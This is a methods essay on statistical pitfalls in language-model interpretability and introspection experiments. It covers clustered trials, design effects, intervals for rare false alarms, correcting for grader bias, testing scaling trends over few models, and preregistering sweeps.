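Repeated trials with one concept are rarely independent. If a model has detected "trumpets" on all of 19 trials, it will probably do so on the next one too, and researchers will learn almost nothing about "bread" from that trial. They should count answers if their claim is about the trumpets vector alone, and concepts if it is about concepts in general. If the result is supposed to hold however the question is worded, they should count prompts, because they can't learn how the model responds to other prompts by running a thousand trials with the same one.

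The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about studies of language in 1973. Researchers tested a small set of words on many people, then drew conclusions about words in general. Their significance tests accounted for variation between people but not between words. Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", because the tests treated the chosen words as a fixed set, as if no others existed. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that ignoring the variation between words or between people could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false findings.

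### What repeated trials are worth

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials per concept, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between concepts. ρ ranges from 0, when two trials with the same concept are no more alike than two trials with different ones, to 1, when a concept gives the same result every time. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. The table shows four ways to run 1,000 trials when ρ is 0.5 and the success rate is 20%.

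| Design | Design effect | Independent trials it is worth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 concepts, 20 trials each | 10.5 | 95 | 4.1 points |
| 200 concepts, 5 trials each | 3 | 333 | 2.2 points |
| 500 concepts, 2 trials each | 1.5 | 667 | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 concepts, 1 trial each | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

Running more trials per concept can't make up for having few concepts. With ρ = 0.5, trials on 50 concepts never give more information than 50/0.5 = 100 independent trials, even if researchers run a million.

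Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the formula on real results. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns grade-school math problems into templates and fills each one with different names and numbers. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With ρ at 0.74, the formula predicts an increase by a factor of 2.8, but the actual factor was 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas each draw of 100 templates used a large share of those available, so the scores from these draws varied less than the formula assumes. When Qiu allowed for this, the prediction was almost exact. Programming tasks from the same repository were much less alike, with ρ at about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as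 much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Researchers can estimate ρ from any study that tests each concept more than once. For their timing experiment, Lederman and Mahowald ran all 821 concepts five times in eight of their configurations. Even if ρ were 0.5, the 4,105 trials in each of these configurations would be equivalent to about 1,370 independent ones, so their study has plenty of concepts, but it has far fewer prompts.

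### Why one prompt is not enough

Many studies repeat whichever part of the experiment is easiest to repeat. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) ran 100 random seeds for each layer they studied in five models, all with one prompt that asks for a list of animals. These runs show precisely how the models list animals when asked in those words, but they can't show whether the models would list tools or cities in the same way.

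Prompt wording can affect a model's answers more than the variable under study does. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models under five personas and reworded each part of the prompt without changing its meaning. For a substantial share of the questions, the rewording explained more of the variation in answers than the personas did.

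If researchers test every one of k concepts with every one of q prompts, the error in the overall success rate has three parts:

standard error² = concept variance / k + prompt variance / q + remaining variance / number of trials

Suppose success rates average 20%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between concepts and 8 points between prompts. With 500 concepts and one prompt, the standard error is 8.2 points, nearly all of it from variation between prompts. With 50 concepts and ten prompts, which also takes 500 trials, the standard error is 4.1 points. A researcher who treated the 500 trials as independent would report 1.8 points in both cases.

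Each prompt also needs many answers, because a single answer mixes the effect of the wording with random variation in sampling. This can make the wording look more important than it is (*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, 2026).

### Calculating an honest error

When every concept has the same number of trials, the simplest method is to calculate a success rate for each concept and treat these rates as the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for questions that a model answers several times, and warns against pooling all the answers.

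For groups of any size, Miller uses clustered standard errors:

clustered error² = ordinary error² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of trials, s is the result of a trial and s̄ is the average result. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different trials in the same group. If trials in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error for one Anthropic model was 1.34 points, compared with an ordinary error of 0.44.

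A mixed model instead estimates the effect of a condition while giving each concept its own baseline. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) used one to re-examine a claim that language models do consistently worse on GSM-Symbolic's new versions of problems than on the originals. The benchmark's 5,000 new versions come from only 100 problems. Of the 20 models retested, only 8 showed a significant change. The other 12 may also have changed, since 100 problems give limited power to detect a difference. But similar drops in many models are weaker support for the original claim than they seem, because all the models answered the same 100 problems.

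That mixed model lets problems differ in difficulty but assumes that rewriting them has the same effect on each. In an injection experiment, some vectors work far better than others, so the mixed model should also let the effect of injection vary by concept. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests letting effects vary in this way where the design allows it.

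Długosz and colleagues obtained their p-values by resampling. In a sweep, researchers would resample whole concepts, each with all its trials, because resampling individual trials would ignore the clustering of trials within concepts.

All these methods need a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates, intervals that should have contained the right score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten templates. The figure was 53% with two repositories and zero with one, because a single group gives no information about how groups differ. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which introduces the evalstats software package, found that most resampling methods gave intervals that were too narrow with fewer than 100 items. *A validity-guided workflow* advises treating results from fewer than about five models as descriptive. Similarly,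 with three prompts, listing the three results is more honest than calculating an interval from them. Another option is to take ρ from an earlier study and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. In Qiu's tests, this brought the coverage of intervals for simple success rates to between 93% and 98%.

### Intervals for rare events

A false-alarm rate of zero in the control trials doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the probability of seeing no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

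f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. The table applies this to three real sets of controls, and gives two-sided intervals for counts above zero.

| Result | Count | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in Lindsey's controls | 0 of 100 | below 3.0% |
| False alarms in Llama's controls | 0 of 50 | below 5.8% |
| False alarms in Qwen's controls | 0 of 30 | below 9.5% |
| Detections with Lindsey's longest random vectors | 9 of 100 | 5% to 16% |
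| Successes in Lindsey's best cell | about 10 of 50 | 11% to 33% |

At layer 80, Qwen claimed detection in 3.6% of coherent answers. With only 30 controls, a false-alarm rate of that size is quite possible, so this result is not evidence of detection. Lederman and Mahowald report that detection rates were significantly above zero, using regressions with one data point per layer. But a rate can't be negative, the layers share the same concepts, and detection rates should be compared with the false-alarm rate rather than with zero. These problems don't change the conclusion at layer 30, where the rate is 53.9%.

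The limits for false alarms also apply only to the prompt the researchers used. Rerunning that prompt with new random seeds can't show whether a different trial number would make the model report apples, as one did with Gemma.

Lindsey's interval of 11% to 33% isn't adjusted for selecting the best cell, and it assumes the 50 trials are independent. He drew the word at random for each trial, so if words could repeat, 50 trials would cover only about 32 different words. In that case, a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between trials with the same word would widen the interval to about 10% to 36%.

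The textbook interval, which is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, should not be used for counts like these. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. For zero false alarms in 100 trials, it runs from 0% to 0%. For two successes in 100, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which the table uses for counts above zero:

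[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate and z is 1.96. For two successes in 100 trials, the formula gives an interval of 0.5% to 7.0%. Miller recommends the textbook interval, mainly for large benchmarks, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of questions. They also found that clustered standard errors were too small in small samples, where only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave accurate intervals.

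### Separating 2% from 0.5%

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model detects real injections 2% of the time and sham injections 0.5% of the time. For yes-or-no results from separate trials, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of trials in each condition. A 5% significance threshold makes z₁ 1.96, and 80% power makes z₂ 0.84. The answer is about 860. Because the formula uses the normal approximation, an exact test needs closer to 1,000 trials in each condition, with about 20 successes expected in one and 5 in the other.

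With 50 trials per condition, five successes in one condition and none in the other fall just short of significance. Six against none is significant, but a 2% success rate produces six or more successes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sets of 50 trials. A sweep with 50 trials per condition therefore can't tell rates this low apart. It can find large effects, since separating 20% from 3% takes only about 60 trials per condition.

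The 1,000 trials must also be independent. If each concept supplies five trials and the correlation between trials of the same concept (ρ) is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8 and the number rises to 1,800. A Bonferroni correction for 75 configurations then multiplies the requirement by roughly 2.3. Choosing one configuration first and running the trials only on that one requires far fewer trials.

### When the grader makes mistakes

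The choice of grader and instructions also limits precision. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated grades for 120 short texts from three models, with four wordings of the instructions and five runs per combination. Repeated runs of the same grader agreed closely, at about 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a single grade had a reliability of only 0.74 once Kishore counted disagreements between models and between wordings as error. Running one grader five times raised this to 0.78, whereas four grades, from two models with two wordings each, raised it to 0.88. These figures depend on the variances Kishore chose for the simulation, but researchers can estimate the variances for their own graders by regrading a sample of answers.

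Adding graders doesn't remove an error they all share. Kishore gave every simulated grader a preference for longer texts, and their average score still passed the usual checks against human ratings, with a correlation of 0.88.

A shared error is most harmful when it affects one condition more than the other. Steered text invites such errors, because a model that rambles about trumpets can look as if it is reporting a thought about trumpets. In this invented example, the injection has no effect on true detection:

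| | Real injections | Sham injections |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True detections, all accepted by the grader | 50 | 50 |
| Other answers that the grader accepts | 76 | 10 |
| Detection rate according to the grader | 12.6% | 6.0% |

The 6.6-point difference has a p-value below one in a million, and more trials would lower the p-value further. Yet the grader grades 95.7% of the answers correctly. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.68, which researchers commonly call "substantial".

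In Arawjo's simulations, high agreement with humans did not prevent false findings. For ratings on a scale, tests on uncorrected grades produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because tests detect a grader's bias more reliably when its random error is small. For yes-or-no grades, higher agreement reduced the risk, but with strong bias the false-finding rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

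The remedy is for people to grade a random sample of the answers in each condition and use it to estimate the grader's error:

corrected rate = grader's rate on all answers + (human rate − grader's rate) on the checked answers

Suppose people check 200 answers per condition in the example and find that the grader wrongly accepted 15 after real injections and 2 after shams. The corrected rates are 12.6 − 7.5 = 5.1% and 6.0 − 1.0 = 5.0%. The corrected difference is 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Arawjo uses a refined version of this method, called prediction-powered inference, which gives the grader less weight when its judgments correlate poorly with human ones.

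Most of the precision still comes from the human grades. If r is the correlation between the grader and the humans, the corrected result is worth about

human grades / [1 − r² × (1 − human grades / all answers)]

human grades. With 200 human grades, 1,000 answers and an r² of 0.4, which is the lowest Arawjo considers worthwhile, that comes to 294.

Grader bias can also hide a real effect. In a demonstration with constructed data, Arawjo compared two versions of a writing assistant using a grader that favored length. The version that wrote more plainly was better by 1.5 points out of 25, but its texts were shorter, and the grader scored it 0.08 points lower than the other. After correction with 15 human grades per version, it was 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

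The people who check the answers should not know each answer's condition, and researchers must not reuse answers that they consulted when writing the grader's instructions. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per condition and sets 15 as the minimum. For rare events, 30 is too few. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of answers, a random sample of 30 will contain no such error 55% of the time, and the correction will then change nothing. When the grader accepts only 20 answers out of 1,000, people can read all 20, but they also need to read a random sample of the rejected answers and give each of these more weight because it stands for many others. Even if they find no mistakes in 200 rejected answers, the grader could still have wrongly rejected up to 1.5% of the rest, which is nearly as large as the 2% rate the researchers are trying to measure.

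## Testing a claim that a capacity grows with scale or training

Precise success rates for several models are not enough to show that a capacity grows with model size. The rates can also differ because the same injection disturbs some models more than others, because deeper models give researchers more layers to search, or because some models say "yes" more readily. A trend over five models also has only five data points, however many trials each model gets.

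### Jumps that depend on the metric

The debate began with test scores. Some abilities seemed to be absent from small language models and then to appear abruptly in larger ones, which is emergence in the scale sense. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the metric. Suppose that a correct answer has ten tokens, that the model must get all of them right, and that its errors are independent. Its success rate is then its accuracy per token raised to the tenth power:

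| Accuracy per token | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

Steady progress on single tokens looks like no progress followed by a jump. A small test makes this worse, because a model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly has about an 82% chance of scoring zero on 200 questions.

Lindsey's success rate has the same property, since an answer counts as a success only if it meets four criteria. If the chance of meeting each one rose from 50% to 70% to 90% across three models, and the criteria were independent, the success rate would rise from 6% to 24% to 66%. A model that was moderately better on each criterion would therefore appear much better at introspection.

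If only a complete answer is useful, as with a password, the jump in complete answers is what matters to the user. The smooth curve undermines only the inference that something new appeared inside the model at a certain size.

An apparent jump can also come from doing only one training run per size. Training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same size can end up with different abilities. Suppose 30% of runs at a small size acquire a capacity and 80% of runs at a larger size do. With one run at each size, there is a 56% chance that only the larger model has the capacity, which would look like a threshold. Several runs per size, each with its own random seed, would show that the larger size only makes the capacity more likely.

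### Steering in five sizes of one model

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found a similar dependence on measurement in steering. They steered five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. At first they added the raw steering vector at a fixed layer, with the same coefficient in every model, and measured the rise in the probability of the target's first token. The effect grew with each increase in model size. They had assembled this procedure from common defaults to see what it would produce. They know of no steering paper that claims such a trend, and cite one that found steering less effective in larger models.

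The same coefficient did not mean the same dose. Depending on the model, the raw vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the activations it was added to. Wu and colleagues therefore rescaled the injection:

h′ = h + c · ‖h‖ · d̂

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activations, d̂ is the concept's direction scaled to length 1, and c is the length of the injection as a fraction of ‖h‖. They also changed the score to the log-probability of the target concept's words minus that of a control concept's words (for example, Tokyo when the target is Paris), so a disturbance that raises both log-probabilities equally doesn't change the score.

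The choice of layer still mattered. At two thirds of the way through each model, with c = 1, the share of concepts that passed all the controls was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25%, from the smallest model to the largest, which could look like a decline. Wu and colleagues then chose the best setting for each model from a grid of 15, using three quarters of their 24 concepts, and measured the effect on the remaining quarter, rotating the quarters so that every concept was measured. The shares became 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%, and the average effect was clearly above zero in every model. The slope was +0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73.

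This doesn't prove that the trend is flat. The largest model is about 4.5 doublings bigger than the smallest, and over that range the interval includes anything from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3. The five models average 12 on this scale, so the data are compatible with a rise of more than a quarter, which is why Wu and colleagues claim only that they detected no trend. To show that a trend is flat, researchers would have to decide beforehand which slopes are too small to matter and then obtain an interval entirely within that range.

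The interval is also too narrow for a claim about model size. Wu and colleagues obtained it by resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models, so it shows how the slope might change with other concepts, not with other models. The average effects vary a great deal from one model to the next:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

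An ordinary regression on these five averages gives nearly the same slope, +0.30, but with an interval from −3.7 to +4.3. Adding Qwen3-32B, which scored 4.9 in a coarser search, reverses the slope to −0.70.

Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. But adding concepts would not average out the differences between models. If models kept varying this much around the line, detecting a slope of 0.3 with 80% power would take nearly 700 models. Differences between model families are even larger. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 29.4, more than four times as high as Qwen3-4B.

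Every Qwen3 model also did best at 80% of its depth, the deepest of the three layers tested. Some might have done better at a deeper layer, by amounts that could differ between models.

### What the factor decomposition leaves open

Wu and colleagues conclude that the original trend appears only when raw units, the first-token score and a fixed setting are used together. They compared raw with rescaled injections, each at a fixed setting and at a setting chosen on held-out concepts, and none of the four combinations had a significant slope.

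But all four combinations used the corrected score, so none of them reproduced the trend they were meant to explain. The trend was no longer significant once the score was corrected. Correcting only the units, or only the setting, might not have had the same result. Testing that would require eight combinations, four of them with the old score.

A non-significant slope is also weak evidence that a trend has disappeared. With raw units and a fixed setting, the slope was +0.22, and its interval (−0.02 to +0.62) only just includes zero. With both corrections, the slope was +0.31.

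The old score is the most likely source of the trend. The dose varied between models but did not rise or fall with their size, so it can't easily explain a steady rise. The same push moves a probability more when it starts near 50% than near zero, as with the control questions for "yes" answers. If the target word had a higher starting probability in larger models, an equal push would have appeared to have a larger effect in them. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

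The fully corrected combination has the same slope as the main analysis, but its interval runs from −2.87 to +4.05, about eight times as wide. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra width to using three prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the number of independent prompts widens an interval by about 40% at most, so something else must differ between the two analyses.

One of their results did hold across all 17 models they tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of cities, explaining 43% to 68% of the variation. With shuffled labels, it explained almost none. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found that the word embeddings of a much smaller model already explained about 45% of the variation in location. The consistent result may therefore come more from what every model stores about city names than from what its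 layers compute. A comparison with random layers would test this.

### Deeper models have more layers to match

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even if one processes text and another images. To test it, researchers give captions to a language model and the matching images to a vision model, then compare how the two models arrange the same items. Because nobody knows in advance which layers should correspond, researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. The best match therefore rises with depth by chance, although slowly, as the √(log M) bound implies.

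Gröger and colleagues found that a model's width, the number d of entries in each list of activations, can also inflate similarity scores. CKA, a common similarity score, compares the overall geometry of two sets of points. When d is large relative to the number of items n, unrelated sets of points line up in some directions by chance, and the expected score rises roughly with d/n. A score based on neighbors avoids this problem. For each item, researchers find the k closest items in each model and calculate the fraction that the two lists share. For unrelated models of any width, this fraction averages k/(n − 1), or about 1% with 10 neighbors and 1,024 items.

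To correct for both depth and width, Gröger and colleagues applied the maximum-statistic test to the best match, shuffling the pairing of images and captions. They then rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (best match − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

τ is the level that the best shuffled match exceeds only about 5% of the time. The comparison covers 204 pairs, each matching one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision models. The table gives the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability.

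| Similarity measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that removes the bias from width | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbors (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The second row suggests that the search over layers caused much of the trend, since the formula already accounted for width. The growth in shared neighbors remains, and Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are close to each other.

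All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure, so calibration weakened the claim that overall similarity grows but not the claim that it exists. The p-values can't show growth because most were 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles.

Some of the trend for linear CKA remained, but a correlation of 0.45 over 12 language models is hard to interpret. It also depends on the choice of models. The RV coefficient, another measure in the study, is mathematically identical to linear CKA here, but Gröger and colleagues calculated it with only four of the vision models, and its correlation after calibration was 0.31.

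A follow-up from September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objects that this comparison changed two things, because shared neighbors are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The follow-up therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each of two models, the measure connects all 1,024 items into the network with the shortest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that the two trees share. After the same calibration, this score also rose with capability.

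The follow-up concludes that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree's 1,023 links. The new score also has a rank correlation of 0.968 with the score for shared neighbors. A better test of global convergence would exclude the nearest-neighbor links.

*What Converges* also required distances to match between the models, giving each shared link a weight that shrinks as its two distances diverge. At a moderate setting, a 10% difference in distance reduces a link's weight to about 0.39. The trend with model size weakened as the requirement became stricter. For language models, the average rank correlation between size and shared neighbors fell from 0.91 with no requirement to 0.38 at the moderate setting and 0.29 at the strictest. The last figure is less informative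 because less than 0.1% of the original similarity remained, so small errors could have hidden a trend.

### Detections and false alarms across training stages

Comparing versions of one model from different stages of training avoids differences in depth and width. But training also changes how readily a model says "yes", so detection rates alone can mislead. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested Gemma3-27B before and after the training that turns a text predictor (the base model) into an assistant. The two versions reported injected thoughts at similar rates, but only the base model also reported thoughts when none had been injected. The base model reported a thought in 39.5% to 41.7% of injected trials at strengths up to 4, and in 42.3% of trials without an injection. The final model averaged 38.2% in injected trials at strength 4, and 0% in trials without an injection.

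Suppose that an injection raises some internal signal, and that the model says "yes" whenever the signal passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold then produces more detections and more false alarms. In the base model the two rates were about equal, so at this setting its answers carried almost no information about the injection. Raising its threshold would have lowered both rates together and could not have produced a 38.2% detection rate with zero false alarms, so the training did more than make the model cautious.

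The effect of a different change to Gemma could be explained by a lower threshold for saying "yes", with no gain in sensitivity. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* removed a direction in the activations that makes the model refuse harmful requests. At strength 2, detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. If the signal follows bell curves of equal width with and without an injection, a model as sensitive as the modified one, but with a threshold strict enough to detect only 10.8% of injections, would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which a set of controls could easily miss. This explanation agrees with the paper's view that refusal training suppresses reports of a capacity the model already has.

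To find which training stage mattered, the paper tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a version from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate was −11.5 percentage points. After direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns to favor the better of two answers, the difference was +9.8 points.

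The injections changed how often the model said "yes", so a negative difference does not mean that the model was insensitive to them. The difference could also come from the grading, because the grader counts garbled answers as failures to detect. Strong injections garble answers, and control trials have no injection to do this.

The published versions differ in their training data as well as in the method, so the paper ran its own training from the fine-tuned version, using 5,000 pairs of answers:

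| Further training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with the preferred answer chosen at random | +0.6 points |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 points |

Comparing a model with one trained on random preferences gives much better evidence than comparing published versions. The random preferences are a null model for the training, because they keep the texts and the method but remove the information about which answer is better.

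The claim that base models lack the capacity is less secure. The paper used layer 37 for Gemma because the final model did best there, and the main comparison did not include a separate search for the base model. Base models are also worse at following instructions, so their false alarms may partly reflect a failure to understand the question. A forced-choice task, such as locating the injection among ten sentences, would be a fairer test.

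### Does introspection grow with size?

Hahami and colleagues conclude from six models that introspection "generally increases with scale". They used three sizes of Llama and three of Gemma, and based the conclusion on each model's best layer and strength. When the Llama models had to locate an injection among five sentences, where chance is 20%, the best score was no higher than chance for the 1B model, about 65% for the 3B model and about 88% for the 8B model. A later experiment used ten sentences and fewer concepts. These are its results before any introspection training, together with those for picking the stronger of two injections:

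| Model | Locating: average | Locating: best | Comparing: average | Comparing: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 15.4% | 30.2% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 100% | 44.1% | 100% |
| Chance | 10% | | 50% | |

Because the later experiment tested every third layer, it searched more settings in the deeper models, about 24 for the 1B model, 40 for the 3B and 44 for the 8B. The difference matters little here. With 500 independent trials per setting, if every setting performed at chance, the best of 44 would beat the best of 24 by only about a third of a percentage point. Luck can't explain how far the 1B model trails the others, or the gap between 65% and 88%.

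The best scores therefore rose with size when there were five sentences. With ten sentences, the 3B and 8B models both had a best score of 100%. The averages did rise, but they depend on which strengths the researchers tested. Hahami and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and used the same strengths in all models, without adjusting for the length of the activations. The 1B model may have needed strengths they did not try.

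The 1B model's score of 30.2% on comparing strengths is also strange. It is even further below 50% than the 8B model's average, which suggests that the 1B model responded to the injections but tended to choose the weaker one. Reversing its answers would give 69.8%, higher than either larger model's average, reversed or not. The score could also be a scoring error, since the paper's tables disagree elsewhere. For the 8B model trained on random vectors, one table gives 44.1% on this task and another gives 10.0%. Under either explanation, the score is poor evidence that the 1B model lacks the information.

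Training the models to locate injections reversed the order of their averages, to 60.6% for 1B, 34.7% for 3B and 28.3% for 8B. The choice of training layers may explain this, rather than small models being better at learning introspection. The paper lists the training layers as 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, which span the whole 1B model but only about half of each larger one. If the researchers used this list for all three models, they tested the larger two at many layers not used in training.

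The Gemma results add little support for a trend with scale. Hahami and colleagues say that the trend is not strictly monotonic, and they highlight one of four combinations of task and concept set, where the best scores were about 85%, 90% and 95%. The largest Gemma model has 26 billion parameters but uses only 4 billion for each token, so where it ranks by size is debatable. The results support the narrower claim that the 3B and 8B Llama models can solve both tasks at some settings, while the 1B model solved neither at any setting tested. The 8B model also beat the 3B model at locating an injection among five sentences.

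### Comparing models with different numbers of layers

A fair comparison gives each model an equal chance to show the capacity:

- Test the same number of layers in every model, at the same fractions of its depth.
- Set strengths as fractions of the activations' length, and cover the range from no effect to garbled text in each model. Equal fractions may still have unequal effects, so a single shared strength is not enough.
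- If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, extend the grid.
- Choose the setting separately for each model on one set of concepts, and measure it on another set that is the same for all models.
- If the searches differ in size, compare how far each model's best score exceeds the best that its own null model reaches. Do not compare p-values, which also depend on the number of trials and shuffles.
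- Report false alarms beside detections, using sham injections at each model's own setting.

### Trends over a handful of models

For a claim about size, each training run is one observation, however many concepts the researchers test on it. The simplest test shuffles the sizes among the models and counts how often the shuffled trend is at least as strong as the real one. With few models, even a perfect ordering may not reach significance:

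| Number of models | Lowest possible p-value for a predicted rise | Correlation needed for p < 0.05 in an ordinary two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.811 |

A comparison of two models can't establish a trend with scale. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B but not in Qwen3-235B, and called this consistent with introspection being more robust in larger models. The result is equally consistent with some other difference between the two models being the cause.

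Researchers can combine model families by shuffling sizes only within each family, so that a difference between developers can't be mistaken for an effect of size. Two families of three models each allow 36 arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.028. Testing the same six models on more tasks does not add arrangements. *What Converges* used this kind of test for its trends, with language families of five, three and four models, which allow 17,280 arrangements. Each language model appeared in 17 of the 204 pairs, so the pairs were not independent, and the test applied each shuffle to all of them at once.

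Even a significant trend within a family may not be due to size. As Wu and colleagues point out, the Qwen3 models are separate training runs that may differ in their data and training methods. Researchers who can train their own small models can hold these constant and train each size several times with different seeds. With four runs at each of two sizes, there are 70 ways to assign the two size labels to the eight runs. If every larger model outscores every smaller one, p is 1/70, or about 0.014.

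## Preregistering a study that can be rerun at will

Researchers who correct for a search can still undo the correction by choosing the null model, the coherence filter or the success threshold after they see the results. Preregistration guards against this by having them record these choices and their hypotheses before they see the data. In psychology it works partly because the data don't exist yet when they register. But anyone can run a public language model at any time, so a researcher could run the whole study privately, register the version that worked, then run it again.

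### What to fix before the sweep

Researchers can preregister a study without predicting the best layer. They can register the grid of configurations and a rule for choosing one, then apply the rule to whatever scores they get.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-part form that suits this kind of study. Before training any model, researchers fill in the first part, stating the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. They fill in the second part after choosing a model but before opening the test data, recording the final settings, any changes of plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data. For a sweep, they would fill in the first part before it starts and the second after choosing a configuration but before running it on the held-out concepts.

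Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the preregistration form while planning to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had to be reminded to commit to exact variables and data transformations. When asked what they would do if the test score was disappointing, three described steps that would reuse the test data, and two of those three thought they could keep updating the registration. Six answers to a hypothetical question can't show how common this is, but the students gave them just after hearing why preregistration matters.

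*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template with fields specific to language models. Researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, the limit on retries, the grading model and its prompt, and the treatment of refusals. If they plan to check robustness over several prompts or models, they list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. The template also allows changes that follow a rule written in advance, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

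To show why these fields matter, Vaccaro tested in 2,430 ways whether language models show anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number just seen. The results ran from below zero to above 1 on a scale where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. Some of this spread must reflect real differences, because the versions include nine models and five questions. But a researcher who reported only a few of the results could have supported almost any conclusion.

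A registration should also state what would count as failure. Otherwise, a researcher who hoped for a detection rate of 20% and gets 4% can still describe the result as encouraging.

### An example for concept injection

This is a short registration for an invented study of detection in one open model:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Under one prompt, the model reports injected concepts more often than random vectors of the same length |
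| Earlier runs | Eleven prompts tried on 40 concepts; full log attached; those concepts excluded |
| Grid | 15 layers, evenly spaced from 20% to 90% of the depth; 5 strengths, set as fractions of the activations' length |
| Concepts | 200 for choosing the configuration; 500 for measurement, held by a colleague until the choice is final |
| Null | For each concept, a random vector of the same length that varies like real activations |
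| Selection rule | Highest detection rate for concepts minus the rate for random vectors; in a tie, the weaker injection |
| Change allowed | If the winner has the highest or lowest strength, add one more strength beyond it, once |
| Grading | In the sweep, a named model version with the attached prompt; in the measurement, two people who don't know the condition read all 1,000 answers, and a third settles disagreements |
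| Exclusions | None; garbled and empty answers count as no detection |
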